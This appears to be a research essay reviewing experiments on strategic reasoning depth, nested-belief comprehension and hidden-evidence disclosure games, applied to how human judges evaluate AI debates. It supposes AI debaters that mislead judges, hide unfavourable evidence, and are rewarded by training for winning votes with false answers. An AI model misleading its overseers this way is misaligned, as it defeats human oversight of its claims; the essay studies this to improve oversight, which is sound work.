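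The shares vary widely between groups. The last column is broader than it looks, because its bell curve includes many guesses of about 5. Only about 13% of the newspaper and magazine readers picked the equilibrium itself. These readers had chosen to enter a number puzzle, so they probably enjoyed such puzzles more than most people.

The paper's title describes what happened after the third step. Nagel and colleagues found nobody in the readers' comments who had stopped at exactly four steps. People who got past two or three saw that they could keep multiplying by two-thirds forever, and went straight to the limit. They only had to spot a pattern, not hold twenty nested beliefs in mind. A judge might do the same with the missing hotel certificate by noticing that the estimate keeps halving and assuming the worst. That would count as very deep reasoning, although it might take only one insight.

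### Games that separate the levels

A single guess is weak evidence of how many steps a person reasoned through. Someone who picks 22 may have reasoned through two steps, or may have picked it because it is their birthday. Other experiments therefore have each person play many games, or use games in which choices are easier to interpret.

Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, had 48 finance and accounting undergraduates in their fourth or fifth year play 12 games in which each player chose one of three actions. They estimated that about 17% of the students were at level 0, with a confidence interval from 6% to 30%, and about a fifth were at level 1. Only about 2% fitted a strict level 2, which assumes that everyone else is at level 1, while more than two-fifths chose the best response to a mixture of types. So people who think about other people's thinking may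 rarely make the basic level-k model's assumption that everyone else reasons at the same level.

*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) used 16 two-player games. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, which is some multiple of the other player's guess. For example, you may guess from 100 to 500 and your target is 0.7 times the other player's guess, while the other player may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 1.3 times yours.

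- At level 1, you assume that your partner guesses at random and averages 500, so you guess 0.7 × 500 = 350.
- At level 2, you assume that your partner expects you to average 300 and so guesses 1.3 × 300 = 390. You guess 0.7 × 390 = 273.
- At level 3, you assume that your partner expects you to guess 350 and so guesses 455. You guess 318.5.
- In equilibrium, you guess 100 and your partner guesses 130.

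Few people would guess 273 by chance, and hardly anybody would guess the exact level-2 number in game after game. Of the 88 people in the main treatments, 43 matched one type's exact guesses in at least seven of the 16 games. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which numbers people looked up before guessing. From the guesses and lookups together, they concluded that most people understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but that many had an oversimplified idea of what their partner would do.

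*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) describes a game meant to make strategic thinking as easy as possible. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious non-strategic request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17.

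Among 108 students in Tel Aviv, 12% asked for 19 shekels, 30% asked for 18 and 32% asked for 17. About a fifth asked for less than 17. The most common level was therefore level 3, a request of 17, which is higher than in most guessing games. It was also the best choice against those students. A request of 17 earned 17 shekels plus a 30% chance of the bonus, or 23 on average, while a request of 20 earned only 20.

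Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used a game that requires no assumptions about level 0. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's earnings depend on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever the others do. Each participant plays two versions of the game in every position. The versions differ only in the fourth player's payoffs, which change that player's best action.

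In the fourth position, a sensible participant switches to the new best action. In the third position, the participant's own payoffs haven't changed, so they have a reason to switch only if they expect the fourth player to switch. In the second position, they must expect the third player to expect this, and the first position requires one more belief of this kind. Kneeland estimated that 93% of participants were rational, that 71% also believed others were rational, that 44% went one belief further, and that 22% went at least one further than that.

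These results show more levels of reasoning than those from Nagel's classroom. The ring may help people by showing them whose choice depends on whose, so that they only have to follow the chain. A debate transcript does not usually show the judge which of Alice's choices depended on what she expected Bob to do.

### An average of one and a half steps

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, summarised a whole population with one number, τ (tau), which is the average number of steps people take. They assumed that the share of people who take exactly *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution:

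f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

The share of people at level k is then τ/k times the share at level k − 1. With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many people at level 1 as at level 0, three-quarters as many at level 2 as at level 1, and half as many at level 3 as at level 2. Camerer and his colleagues chose this distribution because each extra step requires a player to do all the earlier steps and combine the results, which is likely to strain working memory.

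They fitted the model to 24 samples of people playing guessing games and found a median τ of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from about 1.0 to 2.2. They suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for predicting behaviour in new games. A follow-up, *Cognitive Hierarchy*, supports the view that the Poisson version applies generally.

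The level assigned to a guess also depends on the model. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the two-thirds game, that gives an expected average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and a best guess of 26.7. A level-3 player guesses about 23.9. Somebody who picks 24 is therefore at about level 3 in this model but about level 2 in the level-k model.

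The estimates for different groups range widely around 1.5:

| Players of the two-thirds game | Estimated τ |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 2.3 |
| Stock portfolio managers | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 3.7 |

Most of these samples contain only a few dozen people. The estimate for the 20 chief executives, for example, has a 90% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.8.

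Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) found a much lower average in a larger reanalysis, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, which combined ten data sets with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They estimated with more than 99% probability that τ, the average, was between 0.70 and 0.76. Most of the games offered only three actions, which might make deep reasoning impossible to detect, so they also analyzed the four games with more than five actions separately. The median estimate for those games was only 0.22.

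Part of the gap may come from how the Poisson model handles mistakes. It doesn't account for errors separately, so a level-2 player who presses the wrong button looks like someone choosing at random. But Wright and Leyton-Brown also fitted a model that allows for errors at every level, and it still put 32% of people at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. They argue that researchers should take seriously the possibility that many people do not think strategically in these games.

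| Level | Share exactly at this level, τ = 1.5 | Share at this level or higher, τ = 1.5 | Share at this level or higher, τ = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 77.7% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 19.1% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The two averages differ by less than one step, but the difference matters most at the higher levels. Under the first average, about one person in five would reason at level 3 or above, compared with about one in 26 under the second.

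### Ability and beliefs about other people

It matters for debate whether people stop at level 1 or 2 because they can't reason further or because they don't expect anyone else to. If judges underestimate the debaters, a briefing on how the debaters play might be enough to correct them. A briefing would help less if the judges couldn't follow the reasoning.

The magazine contest provides some of the clearest evidence that people's choices depend on their beliefs about other players. Nagel and colleagues read the comments of 50 *Spektrum* readers who had described the reasoning that leads to 0. Only 21 of the 50 then submitted a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers, usually below 10, because they expected other readers not to reason that far. These 29 came closer to the winning number, 14.7, even though they would seem to be worse reasoners than the 21 if judged by their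 guesses alone.

Some readers did better still by testing how people play. Twenty-one said they had run their own trials with friends, relatives or school classes, and about half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One reader nearly won the contest by collecting 150 guesses over the internet, finding that 14.81 would have won among them, and submitting 14.2. This method required hardly any nested beliefs.

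Ability matters too. In a two-player version of the game, the lower number always wins. If you pick 30 and I pick 60, the average is 45 and two-thirds of it is 30. Picking 0 can't lose, whatever the other player does, so a low opinion of the opponent can't explain a higher guess. Camerer and colleagues report that 24 students at Pasadena City College averaged 54.2 in this version, while 24 Caltech students averaged 21.7. Although 0 was the Caltech students' most common choice, many of them picked a higher number.

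Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat depth as something people choose by weighing the benefit of another step against the effort. In their experiments with a version of the 11–20 game, people reasoned further when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponent was more sophisticated. Camerer and his colleagues had earlier found that raising the stakes in a guessing game from $1 to $4 per round roughly doubled the estimated τ. They also noticed that people sometimes took more steps when asked to write down what they thought the others would do. Requiring judges to write down what each debater wants might help them in the same way, though this has not been tested.

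Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether a person's level is a fixed trait by giving the same people two families of games. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and were not correlated across the two. Knowing that one person had a higher level than another in the first family did not help predict who would have the higher level in the second. A developer who picked judges for their scores in a guessing game would therefore have little reason to expect them to reason through more levels in a debate.

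Practice changes people's guesses more than their depth of reasoning. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the average after each one. In one group, the median guess fell from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. People were repeating the same short piece of reasoning from a lower starting point each round. Two steps remained the most common depth in every round when counted from the previous round's average, although counting from 50 would make the reasoning look increasingly deep.

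Nagel also ran a version in which the target was four-thirds of the average, so the guesses rose. From the second round on, the best choice was always 100, and by the third round 59% of people had found it. People learned fastest when the right answer stayed the same. Judges of AI debates may have a harder time learning, because on questions that nobody can check, they don't find out whether their verdict was right, and if the debaters continue to train, the best way to read them may keep changing.

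### From players to judges

Applying these estimates to judges requires choosing how to number the levels. An incentive-aware judge is at level 1 in the sender-receiver numbering, but at level 3 if every best response counts as a level. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a paper about language models, uses a third numbering, in which a player who anticipates nobody is at level 1.

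| With τ = 1.5 | Sender-receiver numbering | Every best response counted |
|---|---|---|
| At least incentive-aware | Level 1 or higher: 78% | Level 3 or higher: 19% |
| At least anticipating | Level 2 or higher: 44% | Level 5 or higher: 2% |

So the share of judges who allow for the debaters' incentives is about four in five or about one in five, depending only on how the levels are labeled. The judges and their reasoning are the same in both cases. With the lower average of 0.73 from the reanalysis, that share ranges from 52% down to 4%.

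This is an illustration, not a measurement of judges. It assumes that a step in a guessing game is about as hard as a step in reading a debate, but Georganas, Healy and Weber found that people's levels do not carry over even between two fairly similar kinds of game. The Poisson formula also calculates the share of people at level 3 or 5 from the average alone, whether or not anyone in the experiments reasoned that far.

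Judges might do better or worse than players. One reason to expect worse is that a judge has to work out what an informed person's choice of words reveals, whereas everybody in the guessing game has the same information and the same aim. The judge's task is closer to what economists call a signalling game. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ to be below 1 in unpublished data from such games. They suggest that people find it harder to interpret another player's signal than to calculate their own expected payoff. At τ = 1, the two estimates for incentive-aware judges would be 63% and 8%.

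On the other hand, everyone knows that debaters want to win. A judge may discount Alice's praise of Alaska out of ordinary suspicion, without working through any levels. Unlike the players in Nagel's classroom, judges may also have hours to think and hear from Alice's opponent, who points out what she left out.

### A panel of eleven judges

If only some people can do the necessary reasoning, one option is to ask several and take a vote. How well this works depends on how those who can't do the reasoning vote. Suppose 11 judges vote independently on a debate that demands as much as level 2 does in the Poisson calculation, so that 44.2% of people reason their way to the right verdict.

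If everybody else guesses between the two debaters, half of the guessers are right by luck. The chance that any one judge is right is then

p = 0.442 + 0.558 × 0.5 = 0.721

If the losing debater's argument misleads everybody else, the others are always wrong and p is only 0.442. In both cases, the panel is right if at least six of its members are, and the probability of this is

P = Σ C(11, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ʲ, for j from 6 to 11

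where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose which *j* judges are right.

| Judges who are right | Others guess, p = 0.721 | Others misled, p = 0.442 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.0% | 18.6% |
| 7 | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 26.2% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Panel is right | about 94% | about 35% |

The same amount of skill produces an excellent panel in one case and a panel worse than a coin toss in the other. In the second case, the panel's vote is also less accurate than a single judge picked at random, who would be right 44% of the time. Adding judges lowers its accuracy further, and a panel of 101 would be right only about 12% of the time.

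Real judges may not err independently either. Suppose the guessers all choose the same side because the same vivid remark caught their attention, and that side is right half the time. The panel is then unanimous and correct when they choose the right side, and correct about 35% of the time, as before, when they choose the wrong one. Overall, it is right about 67% of the time instead of 94%.

Most panels will include some judges who guess and some who are misled by the debater with the false answer. If judges vote independently, a majority does better than a coin toss as long as the judges who can do the reasoning outnumber those who are misled, however many others are guessing. Training makes this condition harder to meet, because it rewards a debater with a false answer for winning the votes of judges who would otherwise guess.

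## How many nested beliefs people can follow

Unlike a player in a guessing game, who has to work out every step alone, a judge may hear one debater explain the other's plan. Psychologists test how much of such an explanation people can follow by giving them stories about who believes what and then asking questions. In one experiment, students followed seven layers of belief about as well as one, but in another, most adults failed at five.

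### Counting orders of belief

The order of a nested belief is the number of mental states stacked one inside another. In the art-fraud argument, the claim that the dealer knew what the buyer thought is second-order. Suppose the buyer also has a lawyer:

| Order | Example | Order if the reader counts too |
|---|---|---|
| First | The buyer thinks the painting is genuine. | Second |
| Second | The dealer knows that the buyer thinks the painting is genuine. | Third |
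| Third | The lawyer suspects that the dealer knows that the buyer thinks the painting is genuine. | Fourth |
| Fourth | The dealer fears that the lawyer suspects that he knows that the buyer thinks the painting is genuine. | Fifth |
| Fifth | The lawyer hopes that the dealer fears that she suspects that he knows that the buyer thinks the painting is genuine. | Sixth |

Children begin to pass spoken first-order tests at about four and second-order tests one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Most adults find the fifth-order sentence hard to follow, at least on a first reading.

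Some researchers also count the reader's own belief about the sentence, which raises every order by one. The psychologist Robin Dunbar uses this count in his lecture *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes* (Dunbar, 2008) and puts the usual adult limit at fifth order. That is fourth order in the first column's numbering, which is used from here on.

### Stories with a memory control

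Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall ran the original story test in 1998, with 77 participants and five stories, according to *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016). In a story from a later version, Sam needs a tax disc for his car and asks his colleague Henry where the post office is. Henry sends him to the wrong street. Sam knows Henry is the office prankster and wonders whether this was a trick, but another colleague, Pete, thinks it was an honest mistake. Participants then answer questions about what the characters think of one another, mixed with questions about facts, such as whether the post office had moved.

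The researchers used the factual questions to separate reasoning from memory. A fourth-order question contains several details to remember, so they compared it with a factual question that did too. In the 1998 study, errors on the belief questions rose little, if at all, up to fourth order, then rose steeply at fifth. Errors on the factual questions showed no such jump.

In *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size*, Stiller and Dunbar (2007) found another sign that the two abilities differ. Scores on belief questions better explained the size of a person's innermost circle of friends, while memory scores better explained the size of the wider circle they saw most often. Citing both studies, Dunbar says around two-thirds of adults reach their limit at or below fourth order, and three-quarters at or below fifth. Fourth and fifth order are both well beyond the one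 or two steps people typically take in guessing games.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) has a much larger data set, comparing language models with 29,259 responses from people in the UK. Each person read one story and judged one statement about it, which ranged from first to fifth order. People who could still see the story while answering did not perform significantly differently from those who couldn't, so forgetting the plot was probably not the main problem. But the human scores in the comparison are a poor measure of how well any one reader did, because the researchers took the majority's answer to each statement. If 60% of people had judged each statement correctly, the human score would have been 100%.

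The original test also had faults. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) reviewed an updated set of its questions and found that 13 of the 50 about beliefs did not contain one continuous chain of mental states. One supposedly fourth-order statement was that Simon imagined Betty wanted to marry Edward, but that Edward wanted to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. A reader can check each part separately, and no part goes beyond second order. Another seven questions had no answer in the story.

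The memory control was also weaker than it looked, because the belief questions had more complicated grammar. They typically had two clauses embedded in the main one, while the typical memory question had none. Some of the errors at fifth order may therefore have come from trouble with the grammar rather than with the beliefs. Van Duijn points out that the ten-million-word Corpus of Spoken Dutch contains no sentence with four or more embedded clauses about mental states; people describe situations this complicated by telling a story instead.

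### Acted and narrated stories

O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories to avoid these faults and filmed each one twice, once with actors playing the scenes and once with a narrator reading the story to the camera. They also made acted and narrated versions of the questions. Sixty-six students at the University of Edinburgh watched a story as often as they liked and then chose between two short videos, only one of which matched the story. The questions went up to seventh order. The controls were factual questions of matching complexity, such as one about Haley's mother's husband's sister's husband's father's wife's son.

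The students answered about 90% of all questions correctly, where guessing would have given 50%, and their accuracy did not fall noticeably as the order rose. Their confidence did fall on the belief questions, so they found the higher-order ones harder than their accuracy suggests.

Acting had mixed effects. When a narrator had told the story, the students did slightly worse on belief questions than on factual ones. But the hardest combination was an acted story followed by a narrated question. The clearest advantage of acted material was in effort. Students replayed narrated questions more often as the order rose, but not acted questions about beliefs. O'Grady and colleagues tentatively suggest that people find nested beliefs easy when they meet them in a social scene. A written debate transcript is more like the narrated material than the acted material.

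### Right answers from part of the chain

One of the stories is about who wants to date whom at a school. In a sixth-order question, students choose between two videos that differ only in whether Chris knows that Megan knows that Stephen knows that Elaine knows how Bernard feels. O'Grady and colleagues reasoned that a student would have to understand everything after "Chris knows" to choose correctly. But in the story, Megan discusses the whole situation with Chris. A student who remembers only that conversation will pick the right video without thinking about Stephen, Elaine or Bernard.

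Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, use the term "partial-chain reasoning" for answering a question about nested beliefs by following only part of the chain. They took a ninth-order true-or-false statement from an earlier test and listed the 16 ways a reader could follow only part of it, starting from either end. Fourteen of the 16 gave the same answer as the full chain. They found similar problems in more than half of the questions in that test and in O'Grady and colleagues' study.

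They therefore wrote stories in which the characters believe different things. In one, a boy called Peter leaves a drawing in a box. His sister hides it behind a bush, the wind blows it under the car, and relatives come and go, each having seen or heard a different part of what happened. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. There are seven possible answers, and most ways of following only part of the chain lead to a wrong one.

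In the first study, 66 people answered fifth-order questions about both old and new stories, with the text still in front of them. They got 80% right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, barely above the 14% expected from guessing. A $4 bonus for answering everything correctly made no significant difference.

In the second study, 30 people got 15% right on the new stories without help. Another 30 got 45% right after Wilson and colleagues offered them £10, told them to take their time and use pen and paper, and led them up to the fifth-order question one belief at a time. The second group also spent more than twice as long on the task. Because they received all the help together, we can't tell which part of it mattered. Even with this help, first- and second-order questions were the only ones that a majority answered correctly on both stories.

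Some of the correct answers were guesses. If *k* is the share of people who worked out the answer and everyone else picked one of the seven options at random, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/7. A score of 45% then means about 36% of people worked it out, and a score of 17% means about 3% did. These figures are rough because the wrong options were meant to be tempting.

Wilson and colleagues' stories may be unusually demanding, with five characters and a picture that keeps moving. Their second-order questions were harder than the ones many six-year-olds pass. Still, the stories are the better guide to debate in one respect. A reader can stop reasoning at any level and still be right if everybody in a story shares the same view, but stopping early may give the wrong answer when one person is misleading another, because their views differ.

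### Using nested beliefs in turn-taking games

In the story tests, the question spells out whose beliefs to think about. Turn-taking games give no such hint. Suppose you and an opponent move a counter along four squares, from A to D. You decide whether to stop at A or move to B. Your opponent then decides whether to stop at B or move to C, and from C you may stop or move to D. You can both see what each square pays:

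| Square where the game stops | You receive | Your opponent receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 | £4 |
| B | £4 | £2 |
| C | £1 | £3 |
| D | £2 | £1 |

If you consider only what your opponent wants, you will expect them to move from B to C, because C pays them £3 and B pays them £2. You would then go on to D and finish with £2, so you'd do better to stop at A. But your opponent can see that you would go on to D, which pays them only £1. A careful opponent will therefore stop at B, and you'll get £4 if you move from A to B. To work this out, you need the second-order belief that your opponent expects you to want D.

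*What Do You Think I Think You Think?* (Hedden and Zhang, 2002) used games with this structure. Students played against either a short-sighted opponent, who looked only one square ahead, or one who predicted the student's last move. The students tended to expect a short-sighted opponent at first and to change their minds only gradually. Although they were adults, the belief they missed at first was of an order that children can follow in a story.

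Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*. When they made the games simpler and strictly competitive, as a debate is, students tended to expect from the start that their opponent would predict their moves. Some kept expecting this of a short-sighted opponent and lost as a result. The competition in a debate may likewise prompt judges to look for a plan behind what Alice says, but it may also lead them to see plans that aren't there.

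In *Stepwise Training Supports Strategic Second-Order Theory of Mind in Turn-Taking Games*, Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018) later tested three ways to improve players' second-order reasoning. Some players began with games that required no thought about the opponent and worked up to the full version. Some had to predict the opponent's move before making their own, and some saw the game as a realistic picture of a physical device. Only the gradual training helped. This is a reason to be cautious about asking judges to write down what each debater will do next, even though a similar request seemed to help people in guessing games. Practice on easy debates might help judges more.

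### Following a belief and producing one

Wilson and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain why following a stated belief is easier than thinking of it unprompted. If A people can each believe one of L things, the number of possible chains of belief at order R is

A × L × ((A − 1) × L)^(R − 1)

The number of possible nested beliefs depends on the number of people, A, and the number of beliefs each could hold, L. There are A × L possibilities at first order. Each further order multiplies the previous number by (A − 1) × L, because each person added to the chain must differ from the one before. In a debate between Alice and Bob in front of one judge, with two possible answers, A is 3 and L is 2. That gives 6 possibilities at first order, 24 at second, 96 at third, 384 at fourth and 1,536 at fifth.

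Suppose somebody tells the judge, "Alice thinks that Bob thinks that you prefer Alaska." This fixes who is in the chain and what the last person believes. Only four of the 96 third-order possibilities remain, which differ in what Alice and Bob each believe themselves. Without the sentence, the judge has to notice that a third-order belief might matter, choose which one to consider, and work out whether anybody holds it. The judge in the one-pixel game faces this problem because nobody explains Bob's silence.

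A speaker can also build up a chain gradually, as Wilson and colleagues suggest skilled writers do in plots, so that the audience never has to take in all of it at once. Dunbar uses *Othello* as an example of how much an audience can follow. Iago intends Othello to imagine that Desdemona loves Cassio and that Cassio loves her. Cassio's love is parallel to Desdemona's, not nested inside it, so it doesn't raise the order. Iago also explains his scheme to the audience in soliloquies. Othello doesn't hear them and fails to work out the scheme until it is too late, though it is no more complicated for him than for the audience.

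No experiment here tests the same people on both following and producing the same nested beliefs, so the size of the gap is unknown. Wilson and colleagues told people exactly whose beliefs to consider, and most still couldn't work out the answer, so people need more help than having the chain named for them.

### When a debater explains the opponent's plan

In the holiday debate, Bob could say, "Alice raised the passport problem because she expects you to overlook the expedited service." This is only a second-order belief. Counting Bob's desire for the judge to believe him would add more layers, but van Duijn argues that people don't normally process such layers, which follow from the fact that somebody is speaking. Most judges should be able to understand Bob's accusation, and they don't have to think of it themselves.

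Whether the accusation is true is a separate question. It claims that an expedited service exists and that Alice was counting on the judge not to know about it. The judge can look up the service, but there is no record of what Alice was thinking, and she may not have known about the service herself. If the judge only has to decide where to go on holiday, the judge can use the fact and ignore her motives. Her motives matter when the judge has to decide how far to trust claims that nobody can check.

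Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice is being misleading. If Bob would accuse her 90% of the time whether or not she was, hearing the accusation should leave the estimate at 30%. If he would accuse her 90% of the time when she was misleading and 45% of the time when she wasn't, the estimate should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.315), or about 46%. The right estimate depends on how often Bob makes false accusations, and he won't tell the judge that. The judge has to infer it from what Bob stands to gain, and so still has to reason without prompting, which the accusation seemed to make unnecessary.

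Alice can respond with a similar accusation: "Bob is talking about my motives because he expects you to forget that he never proved the service would accept your application." Her reply is no harder to understand than his accusation. A judge could understand both and still not know which to believe, or could believe the false one, as Othello believed Iago's lies about Desdemona.

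## How people judge evidence from interested parties

If Bob shows the judge a hotel's inspection certificate, the judge doesn't have to decide whether Bob is honest. But Bob can keep a bad certificate to himself, and the judge then has to decide what his silence means. Economists have studied how well people interpret this kind of silence, using games in which an informed player can hide evidence but can't fake it. These games come closer than guessing games or story tests to measuring whether a judge is incentive-aware.

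### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose hotels have ratings from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and each hotel knows its own. A hotel may show its rating or stay silent, and it wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. As with the certificate scored from 0 to 100, each time the judge becomes more suspicious of silence, more hotels gain by showing their ratings.

| Ratings that stay hidden | Judge's estimate after silence | Hotels that now gain by showing their rating |
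|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. In equilibrium, every hotel shows its rating except perhaps the worst, which gains nothing by doing so, and the judge assumes that a hotel that shows no rating has a 1. The argument holds only if the evidence is verifiable and easy to show, and the judge knows the hotel has it.

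A face-value judge stays in the first row of the table, an incentive-aware judge reaches the second, and an anticipating judge reaches the third. The estimates for the certificate keep halving without end, but with five ratings the reasoning takes only three steps.

### Guessing what a sender hid

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this argument in an experiment with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Both players knew these rules and that all five numbers were equally likely.

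Some people kept one role throughout, and others switched roles at random between rounds. One group also received feedback after every round, including the secret number and the receiver's guess.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
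| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling was only partial. Senders reported most 3s, which they would have had no reason to do with a face-value judge, but they hid more than half of their 2s when there was no feedback. Hiding a 2 was sensible, because receivers who saw nothing guessed about 2.24 on average.

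Receivers were suspicious, but less than they should have been. In the fixed-role group, their average guess was 2.24, while the correct average was 1.73 and a face-value judge would have guessed 3. They therefore moved about 60% of the way from the face-value guess to the correct one. Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, and found that most were either hardly naive at all or almost completely naive.

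The payoffs show how much each step of reasoning was worth. A receiver earned 110 − 20 × |secret number − guess|^1.4 points, so a perfect guess earned 110 and a guess that was off by one earned 90. Applying this formula to the numbers that fixed-role senders actually hid gives the average earnings of a receiver who always made the same guess after silence:

| Judge | Guess after silence | Average points |
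|---|---|---|
| Face-value | 3 | 75 |
| Incentive-aware | 2 | 95 |
| Anticipating | 1.5 | 95 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 92 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from becoming incentive-aware. The anticipating judge does no better when scores are rounded to the nearest point. The judge who reasons all the way to equilibrium does slightly worse, because real senders sometimes hide a 2 or a 3. A judge facing debaters who plan further ahead might gain more from the later steps.

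After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought others had been doing. Senders in fixed roles thought that receivers guessed 2.27 after silence, which was almost exactly right. Receivers were less accurate. They thought only 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. A receiver who believes that many senders with middling numbers stay silent won't see silence as a strong sign of a low number.

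People who alternated between the roles made the same mistake, even though they had hidden low numbers themselves as senders. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task may be more complex because it requires hypothetical thinking. The sender knows the number and only has to predict a guess, while the receiver has to imagine what the sender would have done with each of five numbers. If so, people who can debate strategically may still be too trusting when they judge a debate.

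When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers still lost about the same share of their possible earnings.

Feedback did help receivers guess more accurately. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who learned the secret number every time guessed 1.50 on average when the sender stayed silent, and the true average was 1.46. Fixed-role receivers without feedback still guessed 2.18 on average, when the true average was 1.59. Jin and colleagues also showed people a summary of how often senders had reported each number. The summary contained enough information to work out the right guess, but guesses in the next five rounds did not change significantly.

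The feedback that worked was immediate, repeated, and about receivers' own mistakes. Developers could have judges practice with this kind of feedback, but only on questions with known answers.

### Discussion, familiar settings and partial evidence

Judges might reason better if they could talk to each other, or if the problem were less abstract. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested both possibilities. They paired each sender with two receivers and ran three versions of the game, each with about 100 people. In one version, the two receivers could chat for up to 60 seconds before making separate guesses. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating, and the receivers were customers. The rating cards resembled those that students in England see in restaurant windows.

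Neither change made a significant difference. The average guess after silence was 2.26 in the plain version, 2.23 with discussion and 2.19 with restaurants. The result for discussion is weaker than it looks, because receivers sent messages in only 444 of 1,020 rounds. It still gives little reason to expect that discussion would lead a panel of judges to interpret a debater's silence correctly.

A debate transcript usually contains some evidence from each side. Seeing what Bob chose to show might remind the judge to ask what he left out. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this by giving some senders two secret numbers instead of one. These senders could report both numbers, either one or neither, and the receiver guessed both. If a sender reported only a 4, the receiver could see that the sender had chosen to withhold the other number.

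Senders expected this to make receivers more suspicious. They predicted that receivers would guess 1.97 on average after no report, but 1.75 for the hidden number after a report of only the other one. Senders also reported more bad news, disclosing 33.4% of 1s and 2s when they had two numbers, up from 16.5% when they had one. Even so, they reported exactly one number in over a third of rounds, and in 78% of those rounds it was the higher one.

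The receivers did not become more suspicious. Their average guess for a hidden number rose from 2.25 to 2.58. When the sender had reported the other number, the average guess was also higher than in the one-number game. The senders had prepared for receivers who would take the senders' incentives into account, but the receivers were closer to taking the evidence at face value.

The experiments are similar enough to compare on a single scale. The last column shows what percentage of the way the average guess moved from the face-value guess of 3 to the true average of the hidden numbers. A judge who took the evidence at face value would score 0%, and a perfectly calibrated judge would score 100%.

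| Experiment | Average hidden number | Average guess | Share of the correction made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, fixed roles, no feedback | 1.73 | 2.24 | 60% |
| Jin and colleagues, feedback, last 15 rounds | 1.46 | 1.50 | 98% |
| Montero and Sheth, plain version | 1.96 | 2.26 | 71% |
| Montero and Sheth, discussion | 1.96 | 2.23 | 74% |
| Montero and Sheth, restaurants | 1.82 | 2.19 | 69% |
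| Farina and Leccese, one number | 1.79 | 2.25 | 62% |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | 1.87 | 2.58 | 37% |

Without feedback, people typically made 60% to 75% of the correction they needed. The exception is the two-number game, which most resembles a debate because the receiver sees some of the evidence.

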